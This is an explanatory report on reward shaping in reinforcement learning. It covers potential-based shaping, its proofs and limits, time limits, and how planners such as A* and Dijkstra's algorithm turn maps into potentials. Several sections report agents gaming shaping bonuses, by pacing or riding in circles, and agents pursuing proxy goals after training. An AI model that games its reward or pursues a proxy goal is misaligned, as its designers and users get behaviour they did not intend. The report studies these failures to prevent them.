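# Using approximate plans to shape sparse rewards in reinforcement learning

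## Why give a reinforcement learning agent a plan, and what can go wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The designer writes the rule for giving reward, and the agent has to find the behaviour. For many tasks, the obvious rule gives a reward only on success, such as when a robot delivers a parcel. A reward that is zero almost everywhere is called a *sparse reward*. It defines the goal clearly, but an agent that starts out acting at random may never reach the goal, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from.

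Designers usually know more about a task than that. They may have a map or a simplified simulator, from which a planning program can compute an *approximate plan*: a route, a sequence of steps, or an estimate of how far the agent is from the goal. Because the map or simulator leaves things out, designers can't fully rely on the plan, but they can turn it into *shaping rewards*, extra rewards that guide the agent during training. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) describes shaping as a technique inspired by animal training, in which supplementary rewards make a problem easier to learn. The risk is that the agent follows the plan instead of pursuing the goal.

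### A maze with one reward

In the maze below, the agent starts at S and has to reach the exit X, four cells due north. A wall (#) fills the middle row except for a gap at its western end, so the shortest route goes west, north through the gap and back east, and takes twelve moves.

```
. . . . X
. . . . .
. # # # #
. . . . .
. . . . S
```

The agent's *state* is the cell it is in. Its *actions* are moves north, south, east and west. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The *task reward* is 1 for entering the exit, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move.

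The agent tries to maximise its *return*, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ for the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, the twelve-move route gives a return of 0.95¹¹, about 0.57, while reaching the exit on the fiftieth move gives 0.08. Only discounting makes a short route better than a long one here. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state. Under the best policy, the cell beside the exit has value 1 and the start has value 0.57. The agent has to learn these values from experience, but once it has them, it can choose each move by stepping to the neighbouring cell with the highest value.

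### Why the exit is hard to find

Suppose each episode lasts twelve moves and the agent picks every move at random. There are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, possible sequences of moves, and 25 of them reach the exit, so the agent succeeds about once in 670,000 episodes.

Longer episodes help a great deal in a maze this small. With no time limit, a random walk from S reaches X after about 283 moves on average, because a wrong turn only delays it. In many tasks, mistakes do more harm. For example, suppose a corridor has N steps with two actions at each step, and the wrong action ends the episode. Random choice gets through with probability 1/2ᴺ, so the first success takes about 4,000 episodes on average when N is 12 and about a billion when N is 30. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses a similar chain and argues that it represents sparse-reward problems well,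 including the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The difficulty can also persist after the agent stops acting purely at random. *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) restates a theorem that Whitehead proved in 1991 about ε-greedy agents, which usually take the action they currently rate best and occasionally take a random one. For a certain uniform class of problems, the expected number of observations such an agent needs grows exponentially with the number of steps to the goal.

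*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) shows an example of this with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. In one task, LavaCrossing, a strip of lava with a single opening separates the start from the goal, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. Agents without shaping rewards soon learned to avoid the lava, which ended 61% of episodes in the first 50,000 steps but under 2% by the end of training. Yet 22% of the final episodes ran out of time, and in 88% of those timeouts the agent had never crossed the strip.

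Even after the agent first reaches the exit, a simple one-step learning method learns slowly. It updates its estimate for a cell from the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next cell, so the first success improves only the estimate for the cell beside the exit. The second success carries the improvement one cell further back. If the agent repeats the same twelve-move route, the estimate at S stays at zero until the twelfth success, and with a typical learning rate of 0.1 it is then still less than a trillionth of the reward. Methods that update many steps at once or replay old experience are much faster, but they also need a success to learn from, whereas a shaping reward gives the agent something to learn from on its first move.

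### Where plans come from, and what they leave out

The simplest plan comes from breadth-first search, which spreads outward from the exit one cell at a time. It labels each cell with its *shortest-path distance*, the number of moves left on the best route around the walls. This distance is 12 at S and 1 beside X. A designer with no map of the walls has to use the straight-line distance instead, which is misleading in this maze. It is 3 at the eastern end of the row just south of the wall but 5 at the mouth of the gap, the only way through, so an agent at the eastern end must move farther from the exit by this measure to reach the gap.

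Even a search with a complete map simplifies the task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's search counted only cells, but the agents they trained also spent a step each time they turned. Distances can also ignore danger, since the shortest route may run beside lava, where an agent that still makes random moves is at risk. Accounting for this danger does not always help, though. When the two researchers combined the straight-line distance with a penalty for cells next to lava, learning did not measurably improve.

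When a robot moves through open space rather than a grid of cells, its designers can build a *roadmap*, a graph of sampled collision-free positions joined by feasible local moves, and search it for routes. *PRM-RL*, a paper on long-range robot navigation, describes what the planner provides as an "approximate map" of the robot's possible configurations. Random samples may miss a narrow gap. A segment that is collision-free on the map may also be hard to drive because a real robot has momentum and noisy sensors.

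A *symbolic plan* works at a coarser level. The designer describes each high-level action by its preconditions (what must hold before it) and its effects (what holds afterwards), and a planner chains actions together until the goal holds. In the maze, "pass the western gap" requires the agent to be in the southern room and puts it in the northern one, where it can "walk to the exit". The plan omits the twelve individual moves. Symbolic plans usually go wrong because the description contains a factual error. If it lists a door at the eastern end of the wall that has since been bricked up, the planner can return a plan that is valid under the description but that the agent can't carry out.

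Finally, a plan can be a *planned state trajectory*, a list of the states the system should pass through. Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021), in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, used one to teach a simulated robot to push a box across a table. Each state consists of ten numbers, seven for the position and orientation of the box and three for the position of the robot's tool. They made the plan by hand with a noise-free model, but in the simulation the tool moved at random in 10% of time steps, so the robot could not follow the plan directly. A plan like this is roughly correct but wrong in its details. Schubert and colleagues worry more about a plan that is "globally wrong", which would be useless for exploration and might mislead the agent.

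### Rewarding a plan, executing it, imitating it

A robot can use a plan without reward shaping, by executing the plan and learning only the details. In *PRM-RL*, the robot learns a short-range controller that drives it from one point to another, and the planner still directs that controller when the robot is deployed. If the map is missing a wall, the planner sends the robot to the wrong place, however good the controller is.

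Imitation is a different use again. The learner is trained to reproduce an expert's behaviour, and in its purest form imitation scores only the resemblance: an agent that copies a detour perfectly gets full marks. It also usually needs demonstrated actions, which a bare list of states from a simplified model does not contain. (Many methods mix imitation with rewards, so the boundary is blurry in practice.)

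When designers turn a plan into a reward, the plan influences the agent only through that reward. The agent still chooses its own actions and the task reward still counts, so the agent can discover a route that the planner missed. Designers can also remove the plan after training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the full map to compute their distances, but the agent saw only a window of 7×7 or 5×5 cells, and they removed the shaping rewards when they tested it. This freedom is the main attraction of the method, but it also means that somebody has to check what the agent learned from the plan.

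### Three ways to learn the plan and miss the goal

"It learned the plan, not the goal" can describe three separate failures.

A *changed objective* is a failure in which the best policy under the shaped reward differs from the best policy for the task. Suppose the designer of the maze gives a reward of 0.2 for every move that shortens the distance to the exit and no penalty for moves that lengthen it. An agent beside the exit can step in, collect 1.2 and end the episode, or it can pace between that cell and the one behind it, collecting 0.2 on every second move. With γ = 0.95 and no time limit, pacing has a discounted return of about 1.95, so the best policy never leaves the maze, and more training only makes the agent pace more reliably. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a one-sided bonus of this type in 20 runs across two tasks. No agent learned either task, and the trained policies moved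 in loops in nearly every episode. The standard remedy is potential-based shaping, which penalizes retreat as well as rewarding progress and provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

In a *training shortfall*, the best policy is still the right one, but training stops at a worse one. If the designer applies the potential-based formula to the straight-line distance, the best policy still goes through the gap. Early in training, however, the agent gains reward by walking north to the wall and loses it by walking west, so it spends most of its exploration in the dead end below the exit and may settle there. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, a grid with three sets of rewards that share the same best policy. When the only reward is at the goal, 13 steps away, and there is no time for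 a detour, the number of samples an ε-greedy agent needs grows exponentially with the number of steps to the goal. Small "breadcrumb" rewards along the shortest route reduce the number of samples, and its growth then depends on the spacing between the breadcrumbs. When the breadcrumbs lead into a far corner instead, the agent follows them, gets stuck, and again needs exponentially many episodes to discover the goal.

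Shaping can fall short even when the plan is correct. On a task with an ordinary wall in place of lava, Khabibullaev and Dandekar used correct shortest-path distances in the potential-based formula and gave the agent the 5×5 window. Three of 10 runs never learned and looped until time ran out, while all 10 runs without shaping succeeded. The researchers suspected a small bonus that their version of the formula adds on every step, even when the agent stands still. They reversed its sign, but 2 of 10 runs still failed. They do not settle on a cause, and ten runs are too few to show how common the problem is.

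*Goal misgeneralisation* shows up only after training, when an agent that had seemed to learn the intended goal competently pursues a different one in new situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated mouse in mazes whose walls varied between episodes, with the cheese always in the north-east corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still got around the walls but ran to the empty corner. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, where the agent gets stuck or behaves senselessly. They say two conditions are necessary: training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a *proxy*, another objective that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. They expect agents to favour proxies that give reward more often than the intended objective does. Shaping rewards are frequent by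 design, so "go where the plan led" is a plausible proxy, though their experiments did not involve plans.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if the designer specified the reward correctly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) stresses this point and describes an agent that kept following a guide that had become unreliable, even as the agent's reward turned negative. The proxy also doesn't have to match the goal in every training situation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that a proxy can survive training if the situations that expose it are rare enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the exit is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. A policy that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best return can stop at that policy. Nobody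 would notice such a small shortfall from the training scores.

### What an unchanged best policy does not guarantee

A proof that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged shows only that the objective is the same. It compares the exact returns of finished policies, without accounting for the order in which a learner tries them or when training stops. The potential-based guarantee also holds whether or not the underlying estimate is correct, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. It applies equally to the shortest-path distance and to a random number in every cell, so a designer cannot use it to predict which of the two will get the agent through the gap.

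Goal misgeneralisation can arise when the training task has more than one best policy. If the exit is in the north-east corner of every training maze, "go to the exit" and "go to the north-east corner" produce the same moves and earn the same return. Shaping that preserves the best policies therefore preserves both. Which one the agent follows in a maze with the exit elsewhere depends on the learning algorithm and the variety of the training mazes, and the proof covers neither.

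The failures also show up differently in an agent's scores. An agent with a changed objective can score well on the shaped return but badly on the task reward, even in the mazes it trained on. An agent with a training shortfall also falls below the best attainable shaped return. An agent whose goal has misgeneralised may score well on both in those mazes, so detecting the failure requires testing it in a maze with the exit somewhere else.

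## When does an added reward leave the best policy unchanged?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward whenever it headed towards the goal and no penalty when it headed away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point, because it gained reward on part of each circle and lost none on the rest.

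In slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their account and reduces the problem to a short track. Each move gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back gives -1, so each loop adds 1 to the total reward. Without discounting, the agent can always get more reward by delaying its arrival at the goal.

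Designers still risk changing the best policy when they add rewards. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* describes a review of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, 13 of which included shaping rewards. The reviewers fully characterised eight of those 13. None of the eight used a recognised method to make the shaping safe, and only two acknowledged that they were shaping.

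### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids the bicycle problem. The designer chooses a *potential function* Φ, which assigns a number to each state as an estimate of how promising it is. For a move from state s to state s', the agent receives the task reward plus

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

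where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Every policy that is best with this addition is also best without it, and vice versa. This property is *policy invariance*. It holds for any potential function, including a badly wrong one.

The proof is short. Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

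The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) from the second. The same happens at every later state, so only the two ends of the sum survive:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the agent goes on for ever, γⁿ shrinks to zero and takes the first term with it, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends in a state with potential zero, the first term is zero anyway. Either way the shaping total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Averaging over everything that might happen under a policy π gives

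V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s),

where V is the value of π under the task reward and V′ is its value under the shaped reward. Every policy loses the same amount in a given state, so their ranking stays the same. A policy that falls 0.01 short of the best also still falls exactly 0.01 short.

Klassen presents a second proof, which uses *Q-values*. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which Q(s, a) equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, whose solution is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, subtracting it does not change which action is best there.

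The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) trace a similar result back to Porteus in 1975, under the name "transformation method".

When there is no discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state, so no policy can pace forever. The formula must also include γ in a discounted task. Using Φ(s') − Φ(s) instead gives the agent an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s') on each move that doesn't end the episode. If the potentials are positive, this rewards the agent slightly for staying in promising states, and these extra rewards don't cancel.

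### A corridor with two kinds of bonus

Suppose an agent in a corridor starts ten steps from the goal. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and no other reward. γ is 0.99. The potential is Φ = −distance/10, so it rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal.

Suppose the designer repeats the bicycle mistake and adds a bonus of 0.1 for every step towards the goal, with no penalty for stepping away. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects ten bonuses, worth 0.96 after discounting, and the goal reward, worth 0.99⁹ or 0.91, for a total of about 1.87. An agent that steps forward and back forever collects more, because a bonus of 0.1 on every second move is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 5.03.

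With potential-based shaping, the first step forward adds a reward of 0.99 × (−0.9) + 1 = 0.109, and the step back adds −0.09. Pacing therefore still collects a small net reward, but its discounted total over an infinite future is exactly 1. Walking to the goal also collects a shaping total of 1, and so does standing still, at 0.01 per move.

| Behaviour | Task reward only | With the 0.1 bonus | With potential-based shaping |
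|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.91 | 1.87 | 1.91 |
| Step forward and back for ever | 0 | 5.03 | 1.00 |
| Stand still for ever | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the last column, only the task reward separates the three behaviours.

### What "necessary" means

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other added reward may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of a task, with its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. So for any added reward that lacks the potential-based form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy, though it may not do so in the task at hand.

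In the corridor, if the one-sided bonus is 0.01 instead of 0.1, an agent beside the goal gets 1.01 for entering and only about 0.50 for pacing, so the best policy still walks straight in. The bonus becomes harmful at just over 0.02 per step, but the designer has to know the goal reward and how the agent can move to find that threshold. The potential-based formula preserves the best policy without this knowledge, which is useful when the designer has only an approximate model.

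Whether adding a constant to every reward changes the best policy also depends on the task. In a task that never ends, the constant raises the value of all policies equally. In the corridor, which ends at the goal, an extra 0.02 per move makes standing still forever worth 2, while walking to the goal is worth only 1.10. According to Knox, the general condition is that all possible trajectories from a given state must have the same length.

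A reward change can preserve the best policies in one task without preserving them in every task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) characterises, for each task, the full set of reward changes that preserve its best policies. Other researchers deliberately let the best policy change. Final-volume-preserving shaping, for example, preserves only the set of states where the original best policy ends up.

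### Why the potential must be zero where the episode ends

The telescoping sum leaves a term γⁿΦ(sₙ) for the last state. When an episode can end in different states, the agent's choices affect this term, so the term can change the best policy. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10, while the second gives no reward and has potential 1,000. From a neighbouring state with potential zero, the agent gets 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second. It therefore prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

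The shaping reward adds a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves. The agent never leaves an end state, so it keeps that state's potential. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential of every end state to zero. The shaping reward on the final move is then −Φ(s), where s is the state before the end, and this removes the potential the agent still holds. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move, but the agent then keeps the potential of s.

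Even a single goal can cause trouble when future rewards are discounted. Suppose the designer of the corridor subtracts 2 from every potential, including the goal's. An agent that arrives on the tenth move is left with 0.904 × (−2), or −1.81, which outweighs the 0.91 it gets from the task reward. An agent that never arrives is left with nothing, so the best policy now avoids the goal. (Without discounting, a potential shared by all end states is harmless, provided every policy ends, because every episode then keeps the same amount.)

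### Time limits

Most training runs also stop an episode after a fixed number of moves, and researchers disagree about what the potential should be at that point. Grześ sets it to zero wherever a trajectory stops, even if another trajectory could continue from the same state. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, do the same. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to zero at the goal and in lava but leave it unchanged at the time limit.

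Either choice can be right, depending on what the time limit means. Sometimes the limit is part of the task. For example, a parcel may be worthless if it arrives after the deadline. The state at the deadline is then a real end state with no future value, so its potential has to be zero.

Shaping can change the best policy if the potential is not zero when an episode ends. Suppose the corridor has a deadline of 20 moves and a locked door one cell short of the goal, which the distance estimate ignores. A lift at the start delivers the agent to the goal on the last move with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves it where it was. Under the task reward alone, the lift is worth 0.33 and waiting at the door is worth nothing. If the potentials are left unchanged at the deadline, the final potential contributes −0.82 to the return of an agent that fails at the start, but only −0.08 if it fails at the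 door. With all the shaping rewards included, the lift is worth 0.84 and the door 0.92, so the shaped reward favours waiting at the door, where the agent never reaches the goal. With zero potential at the deadline, the values are 1.33 and 1.00, and the lift is again the better choice.

In other cases, the task could continue past the time limit, but the designer resets the agent to give it fresh experience. A well-designed learner then adds its estimate of the return after the cut-off, which is called bootstrapping. In the shaped task, the correct estimate for the last state is V(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ). When this estimate is discounted by γⁿ, its Φ term cancels the γⁿΦ(sₙ) left over from the telescoping sum. Setting the potential to zero at the cut-off would prevent this cancellation. In both cases, the potential should be zero wherever the learner treats future return as zero, and nowhere else.

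If a learner does not bootstrap at the move limit, leaving the potential unchanged there causes an error that shrinks as episodes get longer. Khabibullaev and Dandekar allow 324 moves with γ = 0.99, so the error at the limit is at most 4% of the largest potential. With the 20-move deadline above and the same γ, it can reach 82%.

Setting the potential to zero at a time limit can also mislead a learner that does not know how much time is left. In one of Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments, the potentials were strongly negative, so the jump to zero produced a large positive shaping reward. In some runs, the learner got stuck returning to the cell where an earlier episode had run out of time.

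### Shaping as a first guess

The theorem concerns policies once learning is finished. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains what potential-based shaping does during learning, at least for a simple learner.

*Q-learning* is an algorithm that stores an estimated Q-value for each state and action in a table. After each move, it changes the entry for that move by a fraction of the error

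r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate in the next state, minus the old estimate. Wiewiora compares two such learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its designer adds Φ(s) to every starting entry for state s. Given the same experience, the two learners make identical changes to their tables.

The first move in the corridor shows why. The shaped learner starts with every entry at 0. Stepping forward gives it a shaping reward of 0.109, so its error is 0.109. The other learner starts with its entries at −1 for the first cell and −0.9 for the second. Its error is 0 + 0.99 × (−0.9) − (−1), which is also 0.109. Wiewiora extends this to every later step by induction.

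For each state s, the two tables differ by Φ(s) for every action. So the two learners behave identically under any rule that chooses actions by comparing the entries within a state, such as always taking the highest-rated action, ε-greedy choice or the common softmax rule.

A plan that enters training as a fixed potential therefore acts as a first guess about how good each state is. Experience gradually overwrites this guess, so a wrong plan slows this type of learner but doesn't permanently change its objective. This also suggests that the ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. With that potential, the best action in each state has a shaped Q-value of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent only has to compare immediate results. A designer who knew these values would not need reinforcement learning, but a planner can try to approximate them.

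Knox recommends that designers generally avoid shaping, and cites the textbook authors Sutton and Barto, who prefer to put knowledge about good behaviour into the initial policy or the initial value function. When values are stored in a table and the potential is fixed, shaping is equivalent to setting the initial values. This equivalence fails when a neural network replaces the table, because a designer can't simply set each of its outputs to a chosen number. Wiewiora expected that shaping might still help when the states are continuous, but left that case to future work.

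### Changing the potential during training

A planner may correct its map while the agent is still learning, and then the potentials change too. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the best policy survives this if the shaping reward is

γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t' is the time at which it arrived in s'. The agent has to give back exactly the amount it received on arrival, even if the potential of s has changed since. With that bookkeeping the sum telescopes as before. If the designer uses the updated potential of s instead, the terms no longer cancel.

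One experiment tested the result in a maze whose best route takes 41 steps. One group of agents received a new random potential between 0 and 50 for each state they entered. For another group, the random number ranged from 0 to the current distance from the goal, which on average rewarded moving away from the goal. Neither potential converged. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, both groups still learned the 41-step route, but more slowly than agents without shaping.

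Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping with potentials and setting the agent's starting values fails when the potentials change during training, because starting values can only include the potentials as they stood before training. Changing potentials can keep influencing the agent's exploration throughout training.

### Adding a constant to the potential

If a designer adds the same number to the potential of every non-terminal state, the potentials still rank those states in the same order, and the best policy stays the same. However, Müller and Kudenko showed that this shift can change learning a great deal.

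When a Q-learner first tries an action, and every table entry starts at the same value, Q₀, the entry for that action rises if the reward, shaping included, is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if it is below. Useful shaping should make the entry rise after a step towards the goal and fall after a step away, and it should not reward standing still. With the original potentials and Q₀ = 0, standing still at the start of the corridor gives a reward of 0.01, so the entry for standing still rises.

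Adding 1 to the potentials gives Φ = 1 − distance/10 everywhere except the goal, where Φ stays at zero. The agent now receives a shaping reward of zero for standing still at the start and −0.005 for standing still halfway along. But the last step has a shaping reward of −0.9, so the agent receives 0.1 on reaching the goal instead of 1.1.

Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potentials raises the shaping reward by b on every move except those that end an episode. Müller and Kudenko recommend choosing b to offset the difference between the usual task reward and (1 − γ)Q₀. They tested this in a grid with a reward only at the goal and with starting values of −1, 0 and 1. The potential was based on the distance to the goal, which is a perfect guide in an empty grid. For each starting value, only the recommended b led to the best policy within 250,000 training steps.

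Learning still depended on the starting values even with a better potential. In a test on a 25×25 grid, the potential was the true value function, which Ng, Harada and Russell had identified as an especially good choice. The agent learned quickly with starting values of 0, but with −1 or 1 it did not learn the task in 100,000 steps.

The constant b also mattered for DQN, an algorithm that replaces the table with a neural network. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, and the reward is -1 per step. The potential was the car's speed, a helpful but imperfect guide because the car also has to slow down to change direction. Agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1. The best results came with b = 1, which offsets the -1 reward at each step. In Cart Pole, where the agent keeps a pole upright and the reward is 1 per step, any b of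 zero or below beat learning without shaping, while any positive b left performance close to zero. Each result averages ten training runs.

No constant works for every potential. Suppose the corridor has 200 cells and the potential is 1 − distance/200. Each step forward raises the potential by only 0.005, while discounting removes 1% of the new potential. Past about halfway, this loss is larger than the gain, so a step towards the goal earns a negative shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko show that continuous potentials always give some small changes the wrong sign. They reduce the problem by using potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal.

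### What the theorem leaves open

How much shaping speeds up learning depends on the learner as well as the potential. Wiewiora cites earlier results that, in goal-directed tasks, learners whose starting values are below the true ones may need exponential time to find the goal. Optimistic starting values reduce this to polynomial time in deterministic tasks. A potential that ranks the states correctly may therefore still leave learning slow.

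R-max is an algorithm that builds a model of the environment, treats anything it has not tried enough as extremely valuable, and repeatedly computes the best policy for that model. Grześ shows that this policy doesn't depend on the potentials of known states, meaning those R-max has tried enough. Only the potentials of unknown states affect where it explores. Asmuth and colleagues had required that the potential never underestimate a state's true value, but Grześ found an error in their derivation and proved a weaker condition. The potential can't be negative in unknown states and must be zero in known end states, but it can take any value in other known states.

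The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids accidents during training. If a pit halfway along the ten-step corridor ends the episode without the goal reward, falling in gives a shaping reward of 0.5, because every end state has potential zero. A step forward gives only 0.104. The shaping total is 1 whether the agent falls or reaches the goal, so the best policy still avoids the pit, but an agent that has not yet learned about the goal reward sees only the 0.5. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted this effect, and deaths in lava more than doubled early in their training runs with a straight-line potential. For a robot that can break, these accidents could matter more than the final policy.

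Knox notes that users of potential-based shaping often overlook its assumptions, including that the learner uses a table. Even without a table, shaping preserves the ranking of any set of policies that start from the same distribution of states, including the limited set a neural network can represent, because the telescoping sum holds for every trajectory. But a network that estimates values has to learn V − Φ, which can be harder than learning V, particularly if Φ comes from a full map and the network's input covers only the agent's surroundings.

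Finally, the guarantee that Q-learning reaches the best policy assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Real training stops after a fixed number of steps, and in Müller and Kudenko's grids, choosing the wrong constant was enough to make training use all 250,000.

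## How do search distances and roadmaps become rewards?

The potential-based formula needs a number for every state the agent may enter, including states it enters by mistake. Most route planners find only one route from one start to one goal. To build a potential function from a planner, the designer also needs distances to the goal from states off that route.

### What one A* run provides

A* is a standard algorithm for finding the cheapest route through a graph. For each state it reaches, it stores g, the cost of the best route found so far from the start. It adds h, a quick estimate of the remaining cost, to get f, the estimated cost of a whole route through that state. A* begins with the start on a list of open states and then repeats the following steps, which Luo and Cai (2025), in *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation*, give in pseudocode:

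1. Take the open state with the lowest f. If it is the goal, trace the route back to the start and stop.
2. Otherwise, close that state and look at each neighbour that is neither closed nor an obstacle.
3. If the route through the current state is the cheapest so far to a neighbour, store the new g and f, remember where the route came from, and put the neighbour on the open list.

In the maze from the start of this report, h can be the number of moves that would remain if there were no walls. At S, g is 0 and h is 4, so f is 4. The cell north of S also has f = 4, so A* tries it next and runs into the wall. Each move west then raises f by 2, because it adds one move to the path and takes the agent one cell farther from the exit. At the gap, f is 12, and from there A* finds the twelve-move route.

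This route is guaranteed to be the shortest if h never exceeds the true remaining distance. The version above never reopens closed states, so it also requires that no move lower h by more than that move's length. The distance to the goal ignoring walls meets both conditions.

When A* stops, its g values measure distance from the start, but a potential needs distance to the exit. On the route, the designer can get this by subtracting g from the route's total length. Off the route, the same subtraction can make a cell seem closer to the exit than it is. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of the row just south of the wall, nine moves from the exit. The cell at the eastern end of that row has g = 2, so subtraction gives a distance of 7. But an agent there has to walk back west, so it is 11 moves away. A potential built from these distances would reward the agent for entering the dead end.

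### One backward search labels every cell

The remedy is to search the whole map from the exit, usually with Dijkstra's algorithm. The algorithm first gives the exit a distance of 0 and every other state a distance of infinity. It then repeatedly takes the unprocessed state with the smallest distance, adds the length of the move between that state and each neighbour, and lowers the neighbour's distance if the sum is smaller. At the end, every state that can reach the exit has the length of its shortest route there. If some moves work in only one direction, such as a drop from a ledge, the search has to follow them in reverse.

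Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that breadth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm and A* all give the same distances on an unweighted grid, where every move counts the same. In practice, one backward search provides all the distances, while A* provides them for one route. When moves have different weights, breadth-first search can give wrong distances, because it counts crossing a muddy cell as one move even if it takes five times as long.

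The designer still has to convert distances into potentials. Khabibullaev and Dandekar divide each distance by the distance from the start and negate the result, so the potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. In the maze, with γ = 0.95, a correct first move gives a shaping reward of 0.95 × (−11/12) + 1, or about 0.13, while bumping into the outer wall instead gives 0.05.

Another choice of potential is γᵈ⁻¹, where d is the shortest-path distance and the exit has potential zero. If every move works as the map predicts, this is the value function of the best policy, the ideal potential from the previous section. Every correct move then has a shaped reward of zero, including the last, where a shaping reward of −1 cancels the task reward of 1. Every mistake has a negative shaped reward, such as −0.03 for bumping into the outer wall at S.

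### When there are too many states to label

In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. A state includes the position of the player and of every box, so the number of states grows very quickly with the number of boxes. In *Potential-based Reward Shaping in Sokoban*, Yang, Preuss and Plaat (2021) ran A* only from the states their agent visited. Each state's potential was minus the number of steps in the solution A* found.

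The agents trained on 100 puzzles with one box, 100 with two and 60 with three, and the results are averages over five runs. On the one-box puzzles, shaping made learning about four times faster. On the larger puzzles, agents with shaping learned to solve the training set within 50,000 steps, while agents without it reached a success rate of about 20%. But A* can't solve harder puzzles in a reasonable time, which leaves the designer without a potential for them.

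The distances in this experiment may also be too long, because A* can return a longer solution than necessary when its estimate h exceeds the true remaining cost. This can happen with two or more boxes, since h adds up the distance from every unplaced box to every empty target.

The reward also departs from the exact potential-based form because Yang and colleagues leave γ out of the formula, although they train with γ = 0.99. Since their potentials are negative, the omission works like an extra penalty on each move. Twelve steps from the solution, this penalty is 0.12, about as large as the task's own penalty of 0.1 per move.

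Pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, which leaves no distance to the goal. When this happens, Yang and colleagues subtract d + 1 from the reward, where d is the distance just before the push, and then stop shaping. The invariance theorem doesn't cover this penalty, but the penalty is unlikely to do harm because it only discourages the agent from making the puzzle unsolvable.

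### Building a potential from a roadmap

A robot in open space can be in infinitely many positions. A roadmap reduces these to a finite graph that Dijkstra's algorithm can search. Suppose a room is ten metres square, with coordinates in metres from the south-west corner. The goal, G, is at (7, 8). A wall runs along the line y = 4 from x = 3.5 to the eastern side, so a robot south of the wall has to pass west of it to reach G.

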